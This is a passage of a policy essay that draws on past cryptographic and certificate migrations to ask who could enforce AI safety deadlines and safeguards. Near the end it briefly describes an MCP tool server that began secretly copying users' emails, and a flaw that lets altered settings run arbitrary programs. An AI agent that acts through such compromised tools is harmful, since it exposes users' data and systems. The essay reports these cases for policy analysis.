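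NIST handled two-key Triple DES more cleverly, giving users five more years but imposing tighter limits at once. If an attacker has 2^*n* blocks of data in both original and encrypted form under the same key, the cipher's strength against the best known attack is 120 − *n* bits. NIST's figure of 80 bits assumed 2^40 such blocks. From 2011 it allowed at most 2^20 blocks per key, or about 8 megabytes, which raised the strength to 100 bits.

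NIST kept to its deadline for phasing out three-key Triple DES. When it set the end-of-2023 deadline in 2019, AES had been available for 18 years.

### The payment card date

In April 2015 the PCI Security Standards Council ruled that firms could not rely on SSL or TLS 1.0 to protect card data after 30 June 2016. Eight months later, the council's *Date Change for Migrating from SSL and Early TLS* (Gray, 2015) postponed the deadline by two years. Stephen Orfei, the council's general manager, told Professional Security that the migration was technically simple but that "in the field a lot of business issues surfaced". The council had received feedback from groups including trade bodies for retailers, hotels and restaurants.

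Under the new plan, payment processors still had to offer a newer version of TLS by June 2016, and everyone else had until June 2018 to switch. This order made sense because a shop cannot switch before its processor does. In the meantime, a merchant whose scan found the old protocols could still pass by showing a written migration plan with a target date.

The 2018 deadline took effect unchanged, and PCI SSC then revised its standard to reflect that the date had passed. Card terminals could keep the old protocols after 2018 if someone verified that no known attack worked on them. That exemption already existed in April 2015, so it does not explain why the second deadline held when the first did not. The extra time and the requirement on processors are likelier reasons.

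### Four browser makers and a pandemic

In October 2018, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla jointly announced that they would drop TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in early 2020. Google's *Modernizing Transport Security* (2018) reported that only 0.5% of Chrome's encrypted connections still used those versions. Website developers would see warnings first, and later everyone would see an error page. Companies could turn the old versions back on until January 2021.

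Mozilla scanned a million popular sites every week and published a "Carnage" list of those that supported nothing newer than TLS 1.1. Mozilla's *TLS 1.0 and 1.1 Removal Update* (2019) put the number at just over 8,000. That September, Thomson wrote in *Intent to unship* (2019) that TLS 1.0 still accounted for 0.46% to 0.68% of Firefox's connections, "much higher than we would ordinarily tolerate" for such a removal. Mozilla would go ahead anyway because it trusted the other browser makers to do the same, and users have no reason to switch browsers if every browser shows an error.

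Firefox switched off the old TLS versions on 10 March 2020. The same month, Netcraft's *Browsers on track to block 850,000 TLS 1.0 sites* (2020) reported that bank and government sites were among those that would stop working. Google then delayed its Chrome release because of the pandemic. According to Mozilla's *Remote pref override to re-enable TLS 1.0*, this left Firefox as the only major browser enforcing the change, at a time when people depended on online services. Mozilla turned the old versions back on remotely on 19 March and told users that it wanted to keep government pages about Covid-19 accessible.

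The main browsers delayed disabling TLS 1.0 and 1.1 only briefly. Mozilla's *It's the Boot for TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (2020) gave 30 June as Firefox's new date, and Chrome and Edge followed in July. Users could still click past the error page, and administrators could still override the block. According to text/plain's *Disabling TLS/1.0 and TLS/1.1 in the new Edge Browser* (2020), the administrators' override ended in May 2021, and the browser makers planned to remove the click-through button in February 2022.

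Internet Explorer took much longer. Microsoft's *Plan for change* (2020) moved its date to September 2020, and the company later postponed it to spring 2021 and then September 2022. Even then, Microsoft changed only the default, which organisations could reverse. Many companies kept Internet Explorer to run old internal applications, so it probably had the hardest cases.

### What separated the dates that held

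NIST, PCI SSC and Microsoft could all enforce their deadlines, yet each moved at least one, so having a named enforcer does not explain the difference.

An automatic consequence for missing a deadline helps because nobody has to decide whether to punish each firm. But the enforcer can still reverse it, as Mozilla did remotely in nine days. Deleting the old code would make a reversal much harder, but firms tend to do this late. Thomson wrote in 2019 that Mozilla's encryption library still contained SSL 3.0, four years after the IETF had banned it, because Red Hat supported old systems that used the library.

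Deadlines with intermediate stages have a better record than single deadlines. Browser makers moved from developer warnings to an error page and then to a full block, and PCI SSC's deadline held once payment processors had a deadline of their own. Stages also let the enforcer see which firms are behind while there is still time to help them.

Product lifetime best matches which deadlines held and which slipped. Most sites could enable TLS 1.2 by changing a setting or updating their server software. Identity cards, payment systems and companies' internal applications take years to replace, and the deadlines that slipped furthest affected such systems. How far the migration had already gone also mattered. The browser makers set their TLS date when 0.5% of connections still used the old versions, while NIST set its date for RSA near the start of the move. Chrome's SHA-1 schedule doesn't fit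 this second pattern, since about 90% of sites still used SHA-1 when it began and the final removal came only weeks late. But SHA-1 certificates expired within a few years, so the schedule suited the product's lifetime.

Seven dates are too few to separate these explanations properly, particularly as the dates that held often had several advantages at once.

### Why use can rise just before the date

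A ban on new purchases can encourage people to stock up, because what they buy on the last day can be used longest after the ban begins. Companies did this with SHA-1 certificates in the last weeks of 2015, even as the share of popular sites using SHA-1 was falling. A fall in total use can therefore conceal a surge in purchases, and the late buyers tend to have the equipment that is hardest to upgrade.

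Rule-makers have found ways to limit this. Mozilla told CAs that any certificate with a short RSA key issued after its cut-off had to expire by the end of 2013, so firms gained nothing by buying late. NIST applied its 8-megabyte limit to keys first used before 2011 as well as to new ones. PCI SSC required new payment systems to use newer TLS immediately but gave existing ones until 2018.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to a system already on the market only if its maker later changes the design significantly. A company that launches just before the rules start can therefore avoid them for years if it makes no major changes to the design.

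### The EU AI Act's timetable

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and phases in its requirements over several years. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as manipulating people | February 2025 | Unchanged |
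| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling users that they are talking to an AI | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk uses | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as machinery | August 2027 | August 2028 |

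The postponements happened mainly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers have kept up to date, records that the European Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest. Some member states had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

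In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed delaying the EU's rules for high-risk AI. Parliament approved the final version in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) says the delay was meant to prevent legal uncertainty. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started.

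The delay drew criticism from opposite directions. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment barely changes this, so Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". Digital rights groups objected that people would go longer without protection from systems that affect their jobs or access to public services. Firms could also reasonably complain, as Brian Smith of Mozilla did about SHA-1 in 2014, that a slipped date penalises those who prepared. Companies that had spent money to be ready by August 2026 were worse off than those that had bet on a delay.

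Still, enforcing the original date would have been hard to defend, because companies had no official standard to follow in August 2026. The mistake was setting the date in 2024 without knowing when the standards would be ready.

The rules for general-purpose models kept their dates, although they are part of the same Act. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office would start enforcing them on schedule. The AI Office was already operating and deals with a fairly small number of developers. Those developers had no official standards either, but the voluntary code of practice was ready in July 2025, about three weeks before their duties began. High-risk systems come from many more companies, which would have answered mostly to national authorities. Both sets of rules had fixed dates, penalties and a place in a staged timetable,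 so the difference was whether firms had something to comply with and somebody to enforce it.

### Deadlines in years, models in months

AI models change much faster than the law. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the text had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the member states added one after ChatGPT appeared. The last rules will not apply until more than seven years after the proposal. Anthropic released five generations of its Claude models between March 2024 and September 2025, or one about every four and a half months. At that rate, the 16-month postponement for high-risk uses covers three or four generations. Since Anthropic retires its models after about two years, those it sold when the Act took effect will be gone before the high-risk rules start.

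Short model lifetimes should make migration easier for developers, who can add a safeguard to the next model instead of modifying one that customers depend on. A deadline of six to twelve months would fit this cycle. It would be much less suitable for a manufacturer that builds AI into a medical scanner, because the scanner takes years to design and approve and then stays in a hospital for a decade. A shared deadline will be too slow for the developer or unrealistic for the manufacturer.

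### Tying a deadline to an event

A requirement could instead apply to each new model when the developer releases it. The AI Act partly does this. General-purpose models released since August 2025 must comply from the start, while older ones have until August 2027. Without the later date, a developer could keep selling an old model indefinitely. The rule also needs to define a new model, or a developer could describe a major upgrade as a minor version. Fines became possible only in August 2026, so it is too early to tell how well this works.

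A deadline can also depend on an outside decision. Under the European Commission's 2025 proposal, the EU AI Act's high-risk rules would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028. Parliament and the member states dropped that condition and made the latest dates fixed, because companies wanted to know when the rules would start. A conditional deadline also needs someone to declare that the condition has been met, and the CA/Browser Forum's 2011 rule on SHA-1 did not assign anyone to do this.

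AI companies have made similar commitments tied to what their models can do. Anthropic's safety policy required stronger protections before it released a model that could significantly help someone make biological weapons. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with these protections, although it had not confirmed that the model had reached the threshold and could only say that it couldn't rule this out. This is the best evidence that a capability trigger can work, since the company accepted the burden of the safeguards without a calendar deadline or a regulator. About a week earlier, however, it had narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet.

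Competition weakens such commitments. Since April 2025 OpenAI's framework has let the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready, arguing that stopping alone would do little good while others continued. Mozilla had reasoned in much the same way when it found Firefox was alone in blocking TLS 1.0. But the browser makers had a shared date to return to, which AI developers lack. Mozilla, Google and Microsoft all set new dates within weeks, and Firefox, Chrome and Edge had dropped the old versions of TLS by the end of July 2020.

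## Finding a gatekeeper who can refuse products that have not changed

A browser maker that misses its own deadline can set a new one, because it can still refuse old connections. Few industries have anyone with that power. Without it, a coordinator has to rely on persuasion, and under that approach more than 98% of web certificates still used SHA-1 in early 2014.

### Why certificate authorities could not ignore browsers

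Browser makers met four conditions for acting as gatekeepers. First, there are few of them. Expanded Ramblings' *Internet Browser Statistics, History and Facts 2026* (2026) gives Chrome 66% of web use in January 2026, Safari 18%, Edge 5% and Firefox under 3%. Second, they can see every certificate, since the browser reads it at the start of each connection. Third, they can reject a certificate through a software update that reaches most users within weeks. Fourth, they lose no revenue by refusing a CA, because their money comes from advertising, devices and other software.

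Whether companies can avoid a gatekeeper matters more than how many gatekeepers there are. An online shop can't serve only Chrome users, so a certificate that fails on iPhones is nearly worthless to it. Safari's 18% share is therefore enough for Apple to set a rule for everyone.

The fourth condition needs a qualification. Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava argue in *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet* that browser makers take no part in the CA market and gain nothing from excluding a CA unfairly. But Google has its own CA, which ranks second in certificates issued, according to the blog Unmitigated Risk. Google still loses nothing by refusing a rival CA, but it might even win some of the rival's customers, so the rival has reason to suspect its motives.

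The CA market is concentrated too. W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market shares of SSL certificate authorities for websites* (2025) puts Let's Encrypt at 64% of the market, GlobalSign at 23% and the next three together at 12%. W3Techs probably counts Google's certificates under GlobalSign, which vouches for some of Google's roots. These are shares of websites, and large commercial CAs have a larger share of traffic. DigiCert has only 2% of sites, but its customers include Facebook and Instagram.

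A ballot in the CA/Browser Forum needs the support of two-thirds of the CAs that vote yes or no, and more than half of the browser makers. Grindal and colleagues counted 192 ballots from 2013 onwards, of which 156 passed, most of them almost unanimously. CAs defeated only four that browser makers supported. These figures overstate agreement in the Forum, because a CA gains little by voting against a rule that browser makers can impose anyway.

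### The ballot that failed

Certificate lifetimes were the clearest test of that power. Long lifetimes slow migrations because old certificates can stay in use until they expire. Mozilla's *Reducing TLS Certificate Lifespans to 398 Days* (2020) says that phasing out MD5 signatures took five years because certificates lasted up to five years, and that SHA-1 took three years for the same reason.

| Certificates issued from | Longest lifetime | Who decided |
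|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | 60 months | The Forum, in its first common rules |
| April 2015 | 39 months | The Forum, in the same rules |
| March 2018 | 825 days | The Forum, in 2017, with no votes against |
| September 2020 | 398 days | Apple, after a Forum ballot failed |
| March 2026 | 200 days | The Forum, in 2025 |
| March 2027 | 100 days | The Forum, in 2025 |
| March 2029 | 47 days | The Forum, in 2025 |

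In 2019 Ryan Sleevi of Google proposed limiting certificate lifetimes to 398 days, with support from Apple and Let's Encrypt. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) explains that a CA could check who controlled a website, reuse the result for 825 days and then issue a certificate valid for another 825. A mistake could therefore last about four and a half years. Shorter lifetimes would also limit what a CA could gain by backdating a certificate, a practice Sleevi had complained about during the SHA-1 migration.

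All seven browser makers that voted supported the ballot, but it failed. Among CAs, 11 voted for it, 20 voted against it, and two abstained. CAs argued that more frequent renewals would disrupt their customers' businesses.

Apple imposed the limit anyway. At a Forum meeting in Bratislava in February 2020, it announced that its products would reject any new certificate valid for more than 398 days, starting on 1 September (Dean Coclin of DigiCert, *Position on 1-Year Certificates*, 2020). Entrust's *Apple Announces 398-Day Maximum Certificate Lifetime* (2020) warned that Apple might also stop trusting the root of a CA that issued longer ones. In May, Adriano Santoni of the Italian CA Actalis asked Apple to put that penalty in writing, because its public announcement didn't mention it (*Upcoming limits on trusted certificates*, 2020).

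Mozilla surveyed the CAs in its root programme and found that all intended to comply by Apple's date. It said it would pursue the same limit even if a new Forum ballot failed. Google adopted the limit too, and its *Certificate Lifetimes* warned that longer-lasting certificates "will not work" in Chrome. TechRadar's *Apple may have just changed a key part of how the internet* objected that Apple had broken with precedent, since the Forum usually set lifetimes. The following year, no CA opposed the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC042* (2021), which proposed a matching 398-day limit on reusing the results of a CA's checks.

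A gatekeeper has the most freedom when its rule applies only to future products. Grindal and colleagues argue that browser makers cannot dictate to CAs, because users will leave a browser that blocks too many sites. This risk restrained Google and Mozilla when they were removing SHA-1 and old versions of TLS. It did not restrain Apple, whose new limit applied only to certificates not yet issued. No site stopped working on 1 September, so Safari's users had no reason to switch.

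### From 398 days to 47

Apple's Clint Wilson proposed the next reduction through the Forum. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) passed in April 2025 with the support of 25 CAs and all four browser makers that voted. No CA voted against it, and five abstained. Six CAs that had voted no in 2019, including GlobalSign and GoDaddy, voted yes.

CAs had several reasons to change their minds. Apple had shown that it would act without them. Automatic renewal had become common, and CAs sell tools for it. Their income also no longer depended on long-lived certificates. The SSL Store's *Industry to Shift to 47-Day SSL/TLS Certificate Validity by 2029* says customers can still buy coverage for a year or more and replace the certificate as often as necessary. It is unclear from the vote which reason mattered most.

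Wilson's ballot spreads the change over three years, from March 2026 to March 2029, on the grounds that nobody could identify every effect in advance. It also mentions a benefit for cryptographic migrations, since a CA will be able to move all its customers to a new algorithm within seven weeks once the change is complete.

The Taiwanese CA TWCA abstained because it considered the last cut in certificate lifetime, from 100 days to 47, too drastic. In the voting statement that AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes, it predicted that some site owners who failed to automate would give up HTTPS altogether. That would be a sensible choice for them, since browsers show a milder warning for an unencrypted site than for an expired certificate. Browser makers could remove the incentive by making the warning for unencrypted sites harsher. The first reduction has gone ahead, and SSL.com began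 issuing 198-day certificates four days before the March 2026 deadline, according to an update to its *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*.

Google has since used the same power to restrict what certificates may be used for. The blog Unmitigated Risk reports that Google gave CAs until June 2026 to stop issuing website certificates that can also identify the connecting customer or machine, and that every major CA published a date for ending them. Ryan Hurst, who writes the blog, thinks Google was right, because payment terminals that relied on such shared arrangements had delayed the SHA-1 migration.

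### Private power and its critics

European CAs have made the most forceful case against the browser makers. In 2023 the EU was finishing a revision of eIDAS, its law on electronic identity. Article 45 would require browsers to recognise website certificates from CAs that European governments had approved. European Signature Dialog's *ESD Experts Support Trilogue Compromise and Emphasize Necessity for Highest Security* (2023), written for a lobby of those CAs, called the browser makers both competitors and regulators of its members. It said they had abused their position, especially by pushing for shorter certificate lifetimes, and that there was "no recourse or oversight" over their decisions.

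The lobby was answering Mozilla's *eIDAS Industry Letter* (2023), which had warned that Article 45 might force browsers to accept CAs that root programmes had rejected, or had removed after repeated failures, and had objected that browsers could no longer set their own conditions. Internet Governance Project's *Fragmenting the Web* (2023) added that a bad CA harms browser makers directly, whereas a regulator is several steps removed. Browser makers' rules also apply worldwide, while a government's stop at its border. And a government that can make browsers trust a CA could use that CA to spy on encrypted traffic, as Kazakhstan tried to do by making citizens install a state certificate.

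Both sides had commercial interests. CAs cannot automate the government-approved certificates, so the certificates are expensive and would give European CAs a protected market. But the complaint about accountability is fair, because a company that wants to become a CA has nobody to appeal to. In the CA/Browser Forum's *2025-06-10 Minutes of the Forum Toronto F2F* (2025), Microsoft confirmed that its root programme was accepting no new CAs and could not say when that would change.

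The browser makers' defence justifies letting them refuse a CA quickly, but not letting them refuse without giving reasons or hearing an appeal. According to iTnews Asia's *EU row over certificate authority mandates continues*, the EU's cybersecurity agency had suggested a compromise in which browsers could distrust individual bad certificates and a transparent body would decide whether to distrust a CA. The EU adopted Article 45 in 2024, and a year later Microsoft was still working to make Edge comply.

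### Migrations that nobody could enforce

Several other internet upgrades had working technology and no gatekeeper. Bucknall and colleagues collected their adoption figures.

| Upgrade | What it does | Standard published | Adoption in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPv6 | Replaces IPv4, which has too few addresses for every device | 1998 | About 50% of internet users |
| DNSSEC | Signs the directory that turns website names into network addresses | 2005 | Under 10% |
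| Secure routing (RPKI) | Lets networks prove which addresses they are entitled to announce | 2012 | About 50% |

IPv6 and DNSSEC each have an obstacle that certificates lacked. A network that adopts IPv6 still has to support IPv4, because the two are incompatible and many sites offer only IPv4, so early adopters had the expense of running both. DNSSEC protects a site's visitors only if the site signs its records and the visitor's network checks them, so each side has a reason to wait for the other.

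Networks that check signatures for DNSSEC or secure routing reject records whose signatures are wrong, but they accept records with no signature, because rejecting those would cut their customers off from most of the internet. A site that adopts DNSSEC can therefore become unreachable if it makes a mistake, a risk that sites without DNSSEC don't face. Chrome's SHA-1 policy instead penalised the sites that hadn't changed.

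The ARPANET, the US defence research network that preceded the internet, is a counterexample. It had one funder and few machines, and on 1 January 1983 its operators permanently disabled the old communication protocol, leaving TCP/IP, which the internet still uses. These cases differ in more than whether they had a gatekeeper, since changing a network's addresses is much more work than changing a certificate. But the slow migrations show that 20 years and a good standard may not be enough to complete the change.

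### Who could refuse an AI product

Nobody in AI meets all four conditions. The table gives a judgement of how the main candidates compare with browser makers.

| Candidate | Few, and hard to avoid? | Can see the safety mechanism? | Can refuse quickly? | Loses little by refusing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Few, but a developer needs only one | In models they serve themselves | Yes | No |
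| Model hosts | One leads, but it is easy to avoid | In files, not in behaviour | For new downloads | Mostly |
| App stores | Yes, on phones | In the app, not in the model behind it | Yes | Mostly |
| Chip makers | Yes | No | For future sales | No |
| Government buyers | One in each country | If the contract requires it | At purchase or renewal | No, they lose the product |
| Insurers | No | Only what the customer declares | At renewal | Mostly |
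| Protocol bodies | Yes, for agent tools | In the specification | No | No |

**Cloud providers.** Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon had 29% of the market for rented computing in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. These companies can refuse customers. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler over violent posts, but Parler was back online with another host about a month later. A developer refused by one cloud provider needs to find only one other that will accept it, whereas a website needs to be accepted by every browser.

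How much a cloud provider can see of its customers' activity depends on the service. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers for business customers. It filters requests and answers by default, and customers need its approval to switch the filters off. It sees much less when customers rent machines and install their own software. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit, but only after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud.

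The cloud providers' main weakness as gatekeepers is their financial stake in the products. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Google develops its own Gemini models and has also invested in Anthropic. A provider that refused a model from a company it had invested in would lose computing revenue and reduce the value of its investment. If it refused a competitor's model, nobody could be sure that safety was the reason. Google's ownership of a CA raises a similar suspicion, but certificates are a much smaller part of its business than AI.

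**Model hosts.** Hugging Face had more than two million public models in 2025 and little financial interest in any one of them. In 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on an abusive internet forum, but copies were already available elsewhere. Hugging Face also scans uploaded files for malicious code. It could check for a standard label or a published safety report in the same way, but learning how a model behaves would require running it at length.

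Card payment processors had more success as gatekeepers with Civitai, a site that hosts image models. In 2025, partly under pressure from them, Civitai banned models made to imitate real people. Like browsers, payment processors are hard for a commercial site to do without. But they know little about AI and tend to refuse whole categories of content, so they are poorly suited to enforcing a precise technical rule.

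Apple's and Google's app stores are the best candidates for gatekeepers of chatbots on phones. A developer needs both stores, and each reviews an app before listing it. In November 2025, Apple began requiring apps to get a user's permission before sharing personal data with another company's AI. The permission request is visible, so a reviewer can check for it by opening the app. In January 2025, DeepSeek's chatbot disappeared from both stores in Italy after the country's privacy regulator questioned the company about its use of data.

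App stores have limited reach because people can also use chatbots on the web and businesses connect to models directly. A reviewer cannot tell whether a developer changes the model on its servers after the review. Apple and Google take a commission on many subscriptions, but losing one app costs them little.

Chip makers could at best help to control who trains a large model, not which safeguards it has, because a chip performs the same calculations whether or not the model has safeguards. Nvidia sold at least 80% of the chips used for AI, by many estimates in 2025. Governments have used export controls to make it refuse customers, and it took a charge of $4.5 billion when the United States restricted sales of one chip to China in April 2025. In August 2025 Nvidia publicly rejected building remote off-switches into its chips, arguing that attackers would exploit them.

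The US federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, and it can demand evidence that an ordinary customer would never get. It plans to use its purchasing power to speed up the migration to post-quantum cryptography. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025.

But buyers choose which features they want, and they may not want a safeguard. In February 2026 the US Defense Department moved to cut off Anthropic because the company would not drop its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department was trying to remove safeguards with the same buying power that a coordinator might hope to use to spread them.

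**Insurers.** An insurer can refuse to cover a firm that lacks a safeguard. In 2022 Travelers went to court to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics maker. The firm had said it protected its systems with a second login step, but after a ransomware attack Travelers found that it did so only for its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. The case shows that insurers have leverage, but its main weakness is that Travelers relied on the customer's own statement until something went wrong. Some insurers are avoiding judging AI safeguards. Since January 2026, standard US policy wordings have let insurers exclude harm from generative AI altogether, which gives a careful developer no advantage over a careless one.

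### Agent tools and the Model Context Protocol

Software agents are the part of AI that most resembles the web. An agent application, such as a coding assistant, connects to tools through MCP much as a browser connects to websites. Each tool is visible to the application when it connects, the application's maker can update it quickly, and the maker loses almost nothing by refusing one tool. By February 2026, 15 months after the protocol's release, there were more than 70,000 potential MCP servers, whereas the internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of machines.

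So far, the application makers have refused few products. One unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark was harmless for 15 versions, then began secretly copying users' emails to an outside address. The official catalogue of servers lets users report bad entries, but its operators postponed scanning the servers' code until a later version of the catalogue.

In April 2026 the security firm OX Security disclosed a bigger problem. When an application starts an MCP server on the user's computer, the standard code passes a command to the operating system without checking it, so anyone who can alter the application's settings can run any program. One proposed fix was for applications to launch only servers they had verified. Anthropic replied that MCP relies on the settings being trustworthy and that application developers were responsible for safeguards. The fix would have stopped every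 existing local server from starting until its author published the information needed to verify it. A browser maker in that position would announce a date for the change and begin with warnings.

Bucknall and colleagues conclude from such cases that security missing from a protocol at the start becomes harder to add as more people use it. They also conclude that a few companies and individuals control the agent protocols, with little accountability to anyone else.

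They support the second conclusion by comparing MCP's governance with the IETF's. A committee of ten volunteers, drawn at random from regular participants, appoints most of the IETF's leaders, and twenty participants can start a process to remove a leader. MCP's two lead maintainers hold their posts for life, and only they can propose changes to how the project is run. The Agentic AI Foundation has capped its top tier at its current eight members. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block contributed the foundation's first projects, so each can veto changes to its charter for its first three years.

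The IETF is less open than its rules suggest. The most prolific 10% of authors wrote between 32% and 42% of its draft standards in the 2010s, and companies pay many participants to attend. The companies that control MCP could block a security measure that did not suit their products. Bucknall and colleagues do not claim that anyone has abused control of MCP, and they accept that a small group may improve security faster than a large one.

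Their recommendations follow what spread HTTPS:

- Protocol developers or others should offer free, automatic scanning and certification of MCP servers.
- The official software kits should warn users by default when an agent connects to an unverified server.
- Large companies and government agencies should require verification for critical servers.
- Policymakers should work with industry protocols early, and judge claims of openness by how a project operates.

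They add that the industry must first define many of the secure features it would require. They also advise expecting agents to be at least as hard to secure as the internet. That may be too pessimistic, because DNSSEC had no gatekeeper, whereas a handful of companies make the most popular agent applications and could all reject unverified servers in an update. It is less clear whether they want to.

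The foundation could improve its design by following the CA/Browser Forum, which counts the votes of CAs and browser makers separately so that neither group can pass a rule without the other. The foundation's board has no separate group for companies that use agents but don't sell them. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a sister body for cloud software, has an equivalent group that excludes sellers.

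Even with better governance, this arrangement would cover tools and not the models that use them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are well placed to refuse a dangerous tool, but nobody is similarly placed to refuse their models.

### Competition law

A gatekeeper that acts together with its rivals takes a legal risk. Under US antitrust law, an agreement among competitors to shut out another firm can be an illegal boycott, while a single firm is mostly free to choose whom it deals with unless it dominates its market. The certificate industry's arrangement fits this distinction fairly well, because Forum members agree on common technical rules but each browser maker decides alone which CAs to trust. Apple also set its 2020 limit on its own, and Mozilla and Google followed with separate policies.

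AI companies could copy that division by using a public standard and deciding independently which products to refuse. A company that refused a product could still be accused of shutting out rivals. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Apple and OpenAI, alleging that Apple shut out rival chatbots through its App Store rankings and its deal to build ChatGPT into the iPhone. If Apple had removed xAI's app for lacking a safeguard, Apple would have had to prove that the safeguard was the real reason. A published test that any app can pass or fail would make that much easier to prove.

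Regulators are also trying to weaken some of the potential gatekeepers. The EU's Digital Markets Act has made Apple allow other app stores on iPhones in Europe since 2024. The competition may benefit customers, but it also lets developers that Apple refuses distribute their apps through another store. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warned in January 2025 that investments by cloud companies could make it harder for AI developers to change clouds, which would be an undesirable way to strengthen the clouds as gatekeepers.

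### Chinese and open-weight developers

Chinese CAs follow the Forum's rules because their customers' sites have to open in Chrome and Safari. Some of them belong to the Forum, and the Chinese browser maker 360 voted for shorter certificates in 2019. A Chinese AI developer depends less on American companies because it can rent computing power from Alibaba, publish its models on Alibaba's ModelScope, and sell to a large market at home.

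In China, a company must register a public chatbot with the authorities before launch, and 346 services had done so by the end of March 2025. Since September 2025, app stores there have also had to check whether an app generates content with AI and, if so, whether it labels that content. This is the closest existing match for a browser's certificate check, because a small number of stores test for a visible feature before they list a product. The registration system also enforces political censorship, so a foreign government would not want to copy the whole system. But the labelling check shows that a law can require app stores to refuse products even when the stores have no commercial reason to do so.

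Two stores in two countries could enforce the same label under different laws if the label follows a common format. The governments would find it much harder to agree on how models should behave, since they disagree about what a model should refuse to say.

Gatekeepers can block open-weight models less easily than Chinese ones. Once a developer has published the weights, a refusal by Hugging Face or Amazon only makes the model less convenient to get or run. A hospital that uses such a model through a large cloud will still have whatever filters the cloud requires.

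### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics of AI safety rules often say that large developers want rules that small rivals cannot afford, which economists call regulatory capture. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025. Having a gatekeeper makes the charge more serious, because some candidates for the role are large developers and some are their investors or business partners.

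The history of certificates offers evidence for both sides. Microsoft cut the number of root certificates it trusted from over 300 in 2016 to below 250 in 2023, and new CAs could not join when Microsoft stopped taking applications. Certificate lifetimes have also steadily shortened, which favours CAs with good automation, including Google's. But Let's Encrypt started in 2015 under the same rules and became the largest CA in the world while charging nothing. It could enter because an established CA, IdenTrust, vouched for its certificates while it waited for browser makers to accept its own root, and because the software that made compliance cheap was free.

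A newcomer in AI would need similar help. If a gatekeeper required a classifier like Anthropic's, a start-up might have to buy one from a competitor, but it could comply cheaply if somebody published a good one with open weights. Supporters of a mandatory safeguard can answer the accusation of regulatory capture most convincingly by giving the safeguard away.

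## Checking compliance and penalising failure

A gatekeeper can refuse a product only after it learns that something is wrong. Until 2011, browser makers relied mostly on auditors to find problems at certificate authorities (CAs). About once a year, an accounting firm paid by the CA compared the CA's procedures with a published standard and wrote a report. In 2011, a break-in at a small Dutch CA showed how much these audits could miss.

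### DigiNotar

DigiNotar, which sold website certificates and supplied much of the Dutch government, had passed its audits before an intruder got into its network in June 2011. In July he used its systems to issue at least 531 fraudulent certificates in the names of Google, Skype, the CIA and others. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July and revoked the certificates it could find, but it missed one that was valid for all of Google's sites. It told neither the browser makers nor the public.

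Somebody used that certificate to intercept Gmail connections in Iran for most of August. Records showed about 300,000 affected internet addresses, nearly all of them Iranian. At the end of the month an Iranian user asked on a Google help forum why Chrome was rejecting Gmail's certificate. Chrome had a built-in list of the keys that Google's own sites could use, so it recognised the fake. It had no such list for most other sites, so a forged certificate for a bank would probably have gone unnoticed.

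The security firm Fox-IT found that one administrator account with an easily cracked password gave access to all of the CA's servers. The public web servers ran outdated software, and the servers Fox-IT examined had no antivirus protection. A technical inspection would have found these faults quickly, but an auditor who mainly reviews written procedures can miss them.

Browser makers removed DigiNotar within days. Mozilla at first spared the Dutch government's certificates, then dropped them too when the extent of the break-in became clear. Microsoft held back its update in the Netherlands for a week so that public services could replace their certificates. The damage was wide because any trusted CA can issue a certificate for any site. Grindal and colleagues explain that users cannot realistically protect themselves by distrusting one CA, because CAs vouch for one another in ways that users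 can't see.

### Certificate Transparency

Engineers at Google responded with Certificate Transparency, which the IETF published as a specification in 2013. It records every certificate in public logs that nobody can alter undetected.

Before a CA issues a certificate, it sends a near-final copy to two or three logs, which Google, Cloudflare and some CAs operate. Each log returns a signed and dated receipt, which commits its operator to adding the certificate within 24 hours. The CA puts the receipts into the certificate. When somebody visits the site, the browser refuses to connect if the receipts are missing.

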